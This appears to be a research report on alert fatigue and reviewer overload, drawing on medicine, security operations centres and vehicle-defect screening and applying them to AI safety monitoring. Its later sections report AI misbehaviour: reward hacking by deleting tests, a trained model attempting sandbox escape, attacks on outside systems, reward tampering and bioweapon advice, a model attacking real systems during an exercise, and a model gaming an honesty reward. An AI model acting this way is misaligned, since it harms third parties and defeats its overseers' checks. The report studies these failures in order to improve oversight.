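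The other ten people could press a key to reverse their previous answer. After corrections, they missed 4% of the tools at 50% prevalence and 10% at 2%, and the remaining effect of prevalence was not statistically significant. About 94% of their corrections fixed a miss. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had pressed the "absent" key too quickly out of habit. In their experiment, responses took less than three seconds on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

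*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport security officers also missed more targets when targets were rare. An "undo" button for recently closed cases would be a sensible precaution for reviewers who work quickly, but it cannot help those who read a case slowly and still misjudge it.

Mind wandering may explain part of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and in 50% for the others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. Their minds wandered more when targets were rare, at least on trials that contained one, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained the results better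 than prevalence did. Dewis and colleagues still believe that rarity has some direct effect, since the margins between their statistical models were often small. Asking people about their attention may have brought it back to the task.

Some kinds of target can be much rarer than the overall prevalence suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, compares this to mammography, in which a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, someone reviewing AI incidents might see some reward hacking every day but a sign of deliberate sabotage only once a year, and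 the common problems would not keep them in practice for spotting the rare one.

### Feedback and bursts of targets

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. The size of the shift is uncertain because small studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

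The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that a "no" was correct, which teaches people to expect another "no". A supervisor on an intake team could cause the same problem by checking every dismissal and reporting back each time, because the reviewer would hear "correct, harmless" hundreds of times in a row. Feedback after a whole block of trials had no reliable effect on the shift, but all of that evidence came from a single publication.

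Feedback can also make people readier to report rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between longer periods of rare targets without it. People remained readier to report a target after the burst ended. In a mammography task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the prevalence effect. All these methods change people's willingness to say "yes", so organisations that use them should expect more false positives as well. Seeded test cases are partly meant to work the same way, though *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them was no better than having two people screen each image.

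Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect on people who classify items along a continuous scale. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people gradually widened their definition of a category as it became rarer. A reviewer grading how deceptive a model's answers are might likewise start to flag mild exaggeration once outright lies become rare. With feedback, people in similar experiments instead became stricter about what counted. An intake team therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will always become more likely to dismiss reports.

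### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have much more experience with unreliable alarms than AI developers do. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the 381,560 audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

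Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded data and found that 88.8% were false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Some unnecessary alarms came from poorly chosen settings. Others were for conditions the staff already knew about, such as alarms that sounded repeatedly for a patient's persistent atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Drew and colleagues recommend sounding that alarm only when the condition starts or stops.

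Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They do recount a widely publicised death in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, and no staff on the unit remembered hearing them.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, tested whether nurses respond more slowly to alarms when recent ones needed no action. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours in a children's hospital. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, only 12.9% needed action in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward. They then timed how long a nurse outside the room took to check on the patient after a potentially critical alarm.

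| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response | Ward: modelled response | Ward: time until nurses had answered 75% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

The median response on the ward was slightly faster in the busiest group than in the quietest, at 8.3 minutes against 9.8. But the slowest responses were slower in the busiest group, where nurses took almost an hour or more to answer a quarter of the alarms. A median can hide delays like these. However, that group contained only 58 alarms, and the study was too small to adjust for differences between patients or for nurses' workload. Nurses may also have good reason not to worry about a patient whose monitor goes off constantly.

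A larger 2017 study by the same team did not confirm the link. It covered 100 children, 38 nurses and 11,745 alarms, 50 of which needed action, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the number of alarms needing no action in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. Nurses responded in 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm for the same patient had needed intervention and in 10.7 minutes if not. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes.

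This makes it less likely that nurses stop reacting to alarms after a noisy couple of hours, but they could still learn to respond differently over a longer period. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded in 4.4 minutes, while more experienced nurses took 8.8. The experienced nurses may have learned to distrust alarms, or to tell which ones can wait.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments and also found that alarm load had only a small effect on responses to the most urgent alarms. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm, and this increased by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour. For low-severity alarms, the median was 132 seconds and increased by one second for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour. If these relationships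 are linear, going from 120 to 240 alarms an hour would add about one second to the response to urgent alarms and 25 seconds to the response to minor ones. Staff seem to keep responding quickly to urgent alarms as the load rises, but this is useful only if the monitor grades severity correctly.

### Repeated reminders on a screen

Doctors also receive silent alerts as text on a screen, which are more like what AI incident reviewers read. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. The researchers wanted to know whether clinicians ignore alerts because they have too much to process or because repeated alerts lose their effect.

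For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. If the added reminders cause this drop, sending too many can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With six reminders, the acceptance rate would fall to about 7%, and the clinician would accept about 0.4 per visit.

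About a quarter of reminders repeated one the clinician had already received about the same patient that year. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats also lowered acceptance by 10%. An AI monitor that sends a new alert every time a known flaw recurs could have the same effect on its reviewers.

Contrary to expectations, clinicians who saw more patients or held more appointments in a year were no less likely to accept alerts, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The workload result is limited because a yearly total cannot show whether someone dismissed an alert during a busy hour. The result on new reminders conflicts with an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Acceptance rates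 also do not measure whether decisions were correct, because clinicians are often right to override an alert.

Newer monitoring devices have not removed the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review published in March 2026, examined 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately turned alarms off.

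Evidence on how to reduce the burden is thinner. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians overrode a smaller share of alerts after the hospital removed irrelevant ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, discusses ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for overriding the most serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a doctor is likely to ignore. Single-site studies have shown that each is feasible, which does not establish that patients fare better. Software that learns from doctors' overrides could also learn to hide serious alerts that doctors wrongly ignore.

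### Evidence against decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people down and makes their later decisions worse. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* summarises some of the best-known evidence. An Israeli parole board made more favourable decisions early in the day and after lunch, and doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, published in January 2026, includes a study of 605,835 financial forecasts in which analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many.

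Most studies of this kind looked for patterns in existing data, and cases seen late in the day may differ from those seen early. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided much of this problem. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data on 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. The 174 nurses used a five-point scale to rate how urgently each caller needed care, so their work resembled triaging incident reports.

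The main comparison used afternoons, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Morning nurses had worked an average of 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and handled about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in nearly random order. If tired nurses avoided mental effort, they should have chosen their usual rating more often or given higher ratings to be safe.

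Morning-shift nurses gave ratings only 0.05 standard deviations higher, and the data were compatible with no difference. In a separate comparison of calls before and after breaks, the small differences were in the opposite direction from what decision fatigue would produce. In all four main tests, the results were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it did.

In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. This increase would look like decision fatigue in a simpler analysis, but evening callers may have more urgent problems, partly because local clinics have closed.

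This is strong evidence against a large effect within an ordinary working day, but the main tests each used only about 2,800 to 9,600 of the 231,076 calls. They also did not measure whether the ratings were correct, so the average could have stayed the same if tired nurses overrated some patients and underrated others. The nurses had software to guide their questions, and nobody asked them how tired they were. The results also do not cover reviewers who have lost sleep during an emergency or worked for months without a proper rest.

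In the 2017 study of alarms, nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of their shift, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. This slowdown may have causes other than tiredness, such as unfinished tasks or nurses' growing familiarity with their patients.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

If most alarms need no action, a nurse who hurries to every one has less time for patients who need help. At the alarm rate that Drew and colleagues recorded, a nurse looking after two beds would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, and spending two minutes on each would take more than six hours. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses decide how quickly to respond by judging how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. In their 2017 study, nurses responded to the alarms that needed action in less than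 a minute on average. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia takes this as a sign that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered.

That figure is encouraging, but it rests on 50 alarms. Slow responses may also have made some alarms look less important than they were. The 2015 study defined an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. If the later study used the same definition, an alarm might not have counted if the problem resolved before the nurse arrived.

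Andersson and colleagues use an economic theory called rational inattention to explain why people sometimes look less closely. Examining a case takes effort, so people examine it only as far as they expect the information to improve their decision. When examining a case takes more effort, they rely more on what they already believed. A reviewer who believes that nearly all alerts are harmless will then dismiss more of them, even without any lapse in attention.

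This kind of discounting may not feel like fatigue. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study published in February 2026, one clinician said that the record system's alerts caused no fatigue because nobody relied on them. If an AI developer only asked its reviewers whether they felt overwhelmed, it could miss that they had stopped reading one monitor's alerts.

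People do not always discount alarms sensibly. Bonafide and colleagues cite a 1995 laboratory study on "probability matching", in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it is right. If a reviewer did this with a monitor whose precision was 4%, and chose alerts at random, they would investigate 4% of the serious cases. It would be better to investigate every alert, if a miss is harmful enough, or to find a way to tell which alerts are more likely to be real.

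Reviewers may also misjudge how reliable a monitor is. If one alert in 126 is serious, there is about a 20% chance that the first 200 will all be harmless. A reviewer who sees such a run might decide that the monitor is useless, although it is working as designed. Unlike nurses, who usually find out quickly whether a patient was in danger, a reviewer who dismisses a serious transcript may never find out, and will remember it as another false positive.

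### What carries over to AI transcripts

None of the experiments above tested people on reviewing a transcript, which can take minutes to hours and often requires working out why a model did something. A hospital alarm, unlike a transcript, makes a noise, and a nurse can often check it by looking at the patient.

Learned discounting seems the most likely to carry over, because it depends on a person's experience of an alert's source rather than on sound or speed. The doctors in Ancker and colleagues' study read text reminders, and accepted fewer of them when they received more. The contradictory results from the children's hospital make it hard to predict how quickly reviewers would lose trust, or how much of their discounting would be a mistake. Security analysts are a closer comparison than nurses because they also read written alerts in long queues.

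The prevalence effect should be a concern wherever reviewers make quick yes-or-no decisions, because it appears in tasks as different as searching for letters, matching faces and identifying cancer cells. If reviewers missed 30% of the eight serious cases flagged at the strict setting, they would recognise 5.6 of them, and the whole process would catch 56% of serious cases instead of 80%. The 30% figure comes from people who looked at each image for a few seconds, so it may be too high for someone who reads carefully.

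The same shift in criterion could do more damage when cases are hard to judge. Auditors looking for sabotage in AI safety research, half of which was sabotaged, had a d′ of only about 0.5 at the 54% threshold, compared with 3.7 for people looking for tools. If rarity shifted the auditors' criterion as much as it did in the tool search, the share of sabotage they caught would fall from 51% to about 22%, and the share of honest work they flagged would fall from 31% to about 10%. This calculation is not a forecast, but it shows why an audit with many planted problems may overstate how well people will do when problems are rare.

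The vigilance decrement is a plausible risk for people who watch agents live. It is less clearly a risk for people who read finished transcripts, because they can stop and go back, though a reader who skims thousands of lines can still miss the important one.

The effect of tiredness is the hardest to predict. The Swedish calls lasted 7.6 minutes on average, so they are a reasonable comparison for short reviews, and the results suggest that a few hours of such work do little harm. But the results cannot show what happens three hours into a single transcript, when a reviewer has to remember what the model said at the start to notice that its later actions contradict it.

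## Workload in security operations centres and vehicle-defect screening

Security operations centres (SOCs), which investigate alerts about an organisation's computer systems, are a closer comparison for AI safety intake than hospital wards. So is the Office of Defects Investigation at the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), where staff read drivers' complaints for signs of dangerous faults. SOC analysts and defect screeners have only a written record of something that happened elsewhere, and must investigate before they know whether it matters. Most records turn out to be unimportant, but a few concern a major data theft or a fault that kills people.

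### What an analyst does with one alert

Many SOCs arrange their staff in tiers. First-tier analysts watch the queue and follow a written procedure, called a playbook, for each kind of alert. When they cannot explain a case, they pass it to a more experienced analyst, and incident responders take over when a case needs forensic work. The alerts usually come through a central program that collects records from many security tools and combines related warnings.

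In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied how analysts decide whether an alert is real. They surveyed 20 practitioners online, then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, mostly for about an hour each. Five of the SOCs were in the UK, and five sold monitoring to other organisations. They recruited participants through their own contacts, so the sample is not representative.

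In one case from the interviews, a customer's systems were sending a lot of traffic to another company. An analyst with an alert like this would check whether the activity was continuing, which programs were running on the server and what the machine was for. In this case the technical records did not explain the traffic, and the analysts spent time investigating before they learned that their customer had recently bought the other company.

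The missing fact is often one that a colleague already knows. Another team was puzzled by a surge of unfamiliar network traffic. It came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them or the networking staff at the next desks. An AI developer's reviewers could waste hours in the same way if nobody gives them a current list of experiments and of what each model is allowed to do.

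Even when first-tier staff correctly escalate an alert, the next tier may fail to act on it. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target. A detection tool found the malware, and SOC staff in Bangalore escalated the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

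Handing over a case is harder when the first analyst cannot explain it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alerts from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alert was a true security problem in 83% of cases, but they could hardly ever justify their answer correctly. A supervisor who checks only the written reasons would learn little about which of those decisions were right. The 83% is also hard to apply to a real queue, where false alarms could make up 99% of alerts and an analyst could therefore match that percentage by closing every alert unread.

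### True alerts with harmless explanations

The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that were false positives. Other figures in the study vary widely. One survey respondent said one in every 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat, while another counted 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Several interviewees distinguished a false alarm, where no security event took place, from what one of them called a "benign trigger". In a benign trigger, the tool detects what it was designed to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, a tool may flag every computer with an outdated version of Java, including those where the company knowingly keeps the old version because its older software needs it.

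It is sometimes unclear whether an alert is a tool's error or a correct match. One SOC's customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The tool had matched the words as its rule required, but there was no database command. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off because it would then miss real attacks.

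Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed false positives are benign triggers. That conclusion rests on analysts' impressions, and the person who gave the 99% estimate worked at a different SOC from the person who said most clearly that benign triggers dominate. Still, the distinction may help explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that practitioners did not regard false positives as a major problem, since analysts can be satisfied that a tool works while finding most of its alerts useless.

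The same distinction affects how an AI developer should read its own figures. In the earlier example, eight of a monitor's 200 alerts were serious. Suppose that in 150 of the other 192, the model did what the monitor reported, such as connecting to an outside server, but a researcher had approved it. The monitor then identified the behaviour correctly in 158 of 200 cases, or 79%, although its precision for serious cases is still 4%. If engineers treat all 192 as detection errors and retrain the monitor to ignore them, it may also learn to ignore unapproved connections. Giving the monitor access to the list of approved experiments would be safer.

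Even then, someone has to check that the harmless explanation is true. During a hacking exercise, an alert that a model is attacking a computer would normally be a benign trigger. But during one such exercise, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems through a connection that should have been closed. A rule that suppressed every alert from approved exercises would have hidden that attack. A narrower rule could suppress an alert only if network records confirm that the target is inside the test environment.

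### How much work reaches analysts

Fourteen of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. Nearly half received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Those who received more than 100,000 worked at large organisations with fewer than 20 SOC analysts. That is over 5,000 alerts per analyst each day, so software must discard or combine most of them before an analyst sees them.

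More recent figures come mainly from surveys by vendors, and should be treated with caution because the vendors sell remedies for the problem they measure. In a survey by the security company Illumio, 92% of respondents said their organisation had had incidents traceable to missed or uninvestigated alerts, including 44% who said this happened rarely, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025). In a survey of 200 professionals by Devo, another vendor, 84% said their analysts unknowingly investigated the same incidents several times a month, as Williams (2025) reports in *SOC analysts face alert overload, duplicate effort, survey finds*.

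Vectra AI's *Alert fatigue explained*, also from a vendor, cites a 2026 survey by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia that put false positives at 46% of alerts. That figure can be compared with the lead analyst's 99% only if the survey and the analyst counted benign triggers the same way. Anton Chuvakin, a security specialist at Google, collected many such statistics and called a lot of them "befuddling, conflicting and useless" in *Anton's Alert Fatigue*.

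According to Vectra AI, a review in *ACM Computing Surveys* groups the causes of alert fatigue into four structural categories. Vectra AI's own list includes false positives, too many separate tools, manual triage, growing alert volumes and staff shortages. Hiring more people would ease only some of these. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* covers 87 core studies of automated screening, including work with language models, and finds persistent gaps in the research.

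A SOC can measure the effect of its workload more directly by timing its alerts. *A methodology to measure and monitor level of operational effectiveness of a CSOC* (Shah, Ganesan, Jajodia and Cam, 2018) adds the time an alert waits in the queue to the time an analyst spends on it, and compares the hourly average of this total with its normal level. It also models what happens when alerts surge, when a new kind of alert slows analysts down, or when staff are absent.

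A hypothetical example shows why a manager should act early. Ten analysts each handle six alerts an hour, and 54 alerts arrive each hour. If two analysts are away for an eight-hour shift, the backlog grows by six alerts an hour and reaches 48, and the team needs another eight hours to clear it after they return. If two replacements arrive after two hours instead, the backlog peaks at 12 and is cleared two hours later. Ignoring random variation, the alerts in the backlog wait a total of 384 hours in the first case and 24 in the second, so responding four times as fast reduces the total waiting to a sixteenth.

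### Burnout without a longer queue

Analysts can also burn out because of how their managers organise the work. *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues, 2015) draws on six months of fieldwork inside a corporate SOC. It attributes burnout to vicious cycles among four factors, which Microsoft summarises as skills, empowerment, creativity and growth.

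An analyst with weak skills gets little freedom to make decisions and so follows the same procedures every day. The analyst rarely has to solve an unfamiliar problem and learns little, so managers still see no reason to grant more freedom. Morale falls each time this cycle repeats. A shorter queue would not break the cycle if the remaining work were just as repetitive.

Performance measures can make triage worse. Some security operations centres (SOCs) judge analysts by how many cases they close, which penalises anyone who spends an afternoon on a difficult one. At SOCs that sell monitoring, analysts may instead report too much. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are afraid not to report a suspicious alert to the customer, so they report many to be safe. This moves the work to the customer's staff and could teach them to ignore the SOC.

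Alahmadi and colleagues distinguish burnout caused by management from burnout caused by too many false positives. The two can occur together, and a study of one SOC cannot show how common either is or how many attacks burnt-out analysts miss. But reviewers at an AI developer who are losing interest may need permission to change the monitor's rules, or time to investigate something that interests them, as well as a better monitor.

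### One screener for 330 complaints a day

The overloaded defect office at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) missed a serious fault in General Motors (GM) ignition switches. The Transportation Department's inspector general examined the office after GM recalled 8.7 million vehicles with the faulty switches. A knock from the driver's knee could move the switch out of the "on" position, which turned off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

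The resulting audit, DOT OIG's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), describes a two-stage triage system. In the first stage, one employee read every complaint the office received, nearly 78,000 in 2014, or about 330 per working day. Other duties took up roughly half of that employee's time, leaving about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. The auditors found that each decision took seconds.

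The first screener passed on about 10% of complaints to eight advanced screeners, who each received roughly four new ones per day. Nothing ensured that anyone would look at the other 90% again. According to the first screener, between half and three-quarters of complaints named the wrong part of the car, and about a quarter gave too little information to tell whether there was a safety problem.

The second stage received far fewer complaints, but its advanced screeners also researched possible defects and wrote proposals for investigations. They sometimes did engineering tests for which they had no training. One screener froze a brake component to see how ice affected it. The auditors said these duties contributed to backlogs in screening.

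### How the ignition-switch defect got through

Complaints describing the defect arrived from 2003, more than a decade before the recall. The auditors identified several points when the office could have connected the switch to the air bags.

| Date | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | A driver reported that knocking the keys shut off the engine; contractors filed the complaint partly under headlights | Poor data |
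| 2007 | Two employees reviewed a police report that linked the switch to the air bags in a fatal crash, but neither recorded the link | Training |
| 2007 | A panel declined to investigate the air bags because it misunderstood when they should inflate, and did not record its reasons | Training and record-keeping |
| 2008 | The screener assigned to monitor the problem left, and nobody took over | Weak follow-up |
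| 2012–13 | Staff read only one of 13 potentially relevant reports from GM, mostly because their software could not open a new file format | Poor data handling |
| 2013–14 | The first screener passed on 27 of 926 complaints about the affected vehicles, or 3% | Possibly overload |

Overload is a plausible explanation for the last row, because someone with 44 seconds per complaint has no time to look for a pattern. The rules of thumb may also have mattered, since the first screener gave engine problems a low priority and drivers often experienced this defect as a stalled engine. The 926 complaints covered any fault in those vehicles, so a rate below the usual 10% does not prove that the screener made mistakes.

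More reading time would probably not have changed the panel's decision. The proposal before its members cited four deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes, and a senior official wanted more information quickly. The panel members wrongly believed that the air bags had not deployed because the drivers were not wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. Three screeners assigned to air-bag cases had no training in air bags.

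Specialisation made the connection harder to see. In 2010 an advanced screener received a report on another fatal crash in which the air bags failed and the switch was out of position. He did not remember reading it, but told the auditors that he would have noted only problems in his own area, which covered engines and speed control. An AI developer that sends reports of deception to one team and reports of security breaches to another could miss a case that involves both.

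Overload and poor data also made each other worse. The office used to ask manufacturers for the documents behind their figures about 23 times a year, but this fell to about four as the workload grew. Four of the eight advanced screeners did not consistently search for similar complaints, in some cases because it took too long, so each complaint looked more like an isolated event.

Unlike the screeners, the auditors knew which defect they were looking for. An air-bag investigator had argued in 2007 that the affected models had about as many air-bag complaints as similar cars. But complaint counts were a poor guide to severity. When the office compared 22 vehicles with possible air-bag problems in 2011, the Chevrolet Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints but fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries.

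There was also a dispute about whether the office lacked money or determination. Its investigation budget had stayed at $10 million for nearly a decade, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Government investigators blast NHTSA in new safety report*. In *Statement of CAS Executive Director Clarence Ditlow*, the head of the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety agreed that the office needed adequate resources but also blamed a lack of will to confront manufacturers.

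The audit gives some support to Ditlow's view. Officials preferred investigations that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of investigations in 2011 and 2012 did. That rate suggests a very high threshold for opening an investigation, since even a much smaller chance of finding a lethal defect could justify one. Screeners learned from rejections. One did not propose investigating a hood that flew open while the car was moving, because earlier proposals about hood latches had not led to investigations.

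### Whether the changes worked

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. By November 2016 it had completed 12, according to a letter from the inspector general (DOT OIG, 2016). Drivers could now attach photographs and police reports to a complaint. A supervisor had to reassign a monitored problem when its screener left, and any proposal still undecided after six weeks went automatically to the next panel meeting. A new scoring system rated possible defects by frequency and severity. The office also reorganised its investigators by manufacturer instead of by vehicle system, which should make it easier to connect faults in different parts of the same car.

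Quality control for complaint screening was still unfinished. A recommendation also counted as complete once the agency showed that it had acted, whether or not the agency then caught more defects. In February 2016, DOT OIG's follow-up audit (2016) found that the office had written a training plan in response to a 2011 recommendation but had not carried it out.

A later audit, DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), shows that the office's staff grew by 63%, from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021. The office received 75,267 complaints in 2019, slightly fewer than in 2014. Yet the number of new investigations of the two main types hardly changed, from about 23 a year in 2015–17 to 21 a year in 2018–21.

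The extra staff may still have achieved something. Manufacturers often recall vehicles after informal talks with the office, before it opens an investigation, and the agency oversaw 966 recalls in 2019. Delays are stronger evidence of a continuing problem. In the auditors' sample from 2018 and 2019, 26 of 27 investigations missed their target. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617 days. The average in a 2021 sample was 296 days, but half of the eight investigations in that sample were still open, so some of the apparent improvement may only reflect their later start.

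Staff blamed limited resources and a surge in correspondence, but also slow approvals and the time it took to word refusals tactfully. The new scores did not reliably speed up urgent cases. Of 182 possible defects under review in September 2021, 41% had no priority score, and some of those involved fires or fuel leaks. The auditors followed ten with the highest scores, and the office was still reviewing five of them more than eight months later.

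Weak follow-up had also persisted. In one case the office decided not to investigate because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. Four months later the manufacturer could not recall the discussion and had done nothing. NHTSA replied that it does not wait for an investigation to close before holding a manufacturer accountable, according to Global News.

The office was also slow to retire the separate databases that made it hard for investigators to connect related defects. One investigator told the auditors that some were meant to last six months but stayed in use for nearly six years. At the time of the 2023 audit, the office aimed to finish combining its systems by 2025.

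## Warnings missed or wrongly dismissed at AI developers

Most public evidence about failed reviews at AI developers comes from the companies' own accounts. In the most direct of these, a post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic admits that its reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives.

### Flags on training environments

These flags concerned training environments. An environment consists of a practice task, the software in which the model works on it, and a way of scoring the result. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a coding environment gives full marks whenever no test fails. A model can then get full marks by deleting the tests, which is called reward hacking, and training reinforces the deletion as if it were good programming.

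By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had software that reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. Defects were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them, so in queueing terms, utilisation had passed 100%.

Anthropic responded by freezing the addition of new environments for about a month, starting in April. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and faulty configuration, and reinstated them only after they were fixed. It also asked environment owners to use the freeze to test their environments, and rebuilt its review process.

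Some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags on them. Other flawed environments never triggered a flag. Anthropic does not give the number of wrong dismissals, the reviewers' error rate or the cause of the errors.

An error rate would need careful definition. Suppose monitors raise 1,000 flags, of which 800 are correct, and reviewers dismiss 200 flags, including 40 of the correct ones. Then 20% of the dismissals are wrong, which indicates how far to trust a closed case. But reviewers have dismissed only 5% of the correct flags, which is the measure of how much they miss.

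Overload is a plausible cause, since Anthropic describes the system the reviewers were working in as under strain. The reviewers may also have lacked information or followed loose rules. The company's remedies fit that explanation better, since they would do little for tired reviewers. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its monitors more precise.

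Stricter criteria also take time to apply. If each review takes 20% longer, a reviewer who was busy 80% of the time is now busy 96% of the time. In a simple queue with random arrivals, the average wait becomes about seven times as long. More precise monitors would offset this by sending fewer false positives.

### What a flawed environment can teach a model

If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a warning about a flawed environment, the environment stays in use and can reward the same cheating in every later attempt, whereas a wrongly dismissed flag on a transcript concerns something that has already happened.

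To test how much harm this could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that quality reviews had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

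The experiment shows that reward hacking in training can lead to much more serious behaviour elsewhere, but not how many wrongly dismissed warnings it would take to cause this. Anthropic deliberately concentrated the bad environments, whereas a production run mixes them with sound ones.

In August, Anthropic suspected that flawed environments had contributed to its own incidents, but this remains uncertain. Its September assessment found no single root cause for the biased reasoning that led Claude Mythos 5 to treat the real internet as a simulation. This reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. The assessment also found recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task, which is closer to what the 80 environments produced.

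Anthropic had caught an earlier warning in time. In February, staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant for honesty. The company stopped early enough that it had to discard only three days of training, and it changed the environments before resuming.

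Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. If that happened, monitors that read this reasoning would miss more problems, and reviewers would receive fewer alerts.

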